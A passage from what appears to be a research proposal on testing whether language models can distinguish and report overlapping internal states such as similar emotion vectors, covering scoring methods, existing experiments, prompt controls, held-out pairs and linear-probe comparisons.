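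Ordinary accuracy would be too lenient a score. Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences by whether each score was above its median. With this method and normally distributed scores, the labels for two states agree on 68% of sentences if the scores correlate at 0.54, and on 90% if they correlate at 0.95. At the higher correlation, a model that always reported the neighbouring state instead of the correct one could still be right 90% of the time, and only about 26 of 256 examples would help it learn the difference. The test should therefore include many examples in which the two labels differ, and penalise the model for reporting the neighbouring state.

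The table shows which parts of this test already exist.

| Part of the test | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with several cosines | Emotion vectors with a wide range of known cosines | Training on matched pairs of these vectors |
| One state changed, the other fixed | Injections of single concepts, as in the experiments by Fonseca Rivera and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | A check that the neighbouring state did not change |
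| Identical visible text | The location tasks of Hahami and colleagues, Rubin and colleagues and Zou and colleagues | The same control for reports of similar emotions |
| Trials with no change | Fonseca Rivera's trials without injections and the "none" answer in Zou and colleagues' task | More varied situations, including unusual text |
| Penalty for the wrong neighbour | Fonseca Rivera's count of wrong names and the mutual information measured by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Answer lists that always include a close neighbour |

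Researchers should also test whether better instructions work as well as training. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, a more informative prompt alone raised the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If a model can distinguish two emotions as well with a good prompt as it can after fine-tuning, it already had a way to distinguish them before the fine-tuning.

Some pairs of states should be left out of training and used for testing. A model might learn a separate correction for each pair in training, such as subtracting some anger from its sadness report. That would be enough to show that overlap does not prevent specific reports of those two states. Success on the held-out pairs would show that the model had learned something more general, which would be more useful for states that nobody had thought to include.

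A linear probe trained on the same trials would help identify what limits the reports. If both the probe and the trained model became less accurate as the cosine between two directions rose, the added noise from separating overlapping directions would be a likely cause. If only the model became less accurate, it would be failing to use a distinction that its activations contain. If training brought the model close to the probe's accuracy even for pairs with high cosines, overlap could not have been the main reason the model confused those states before training.
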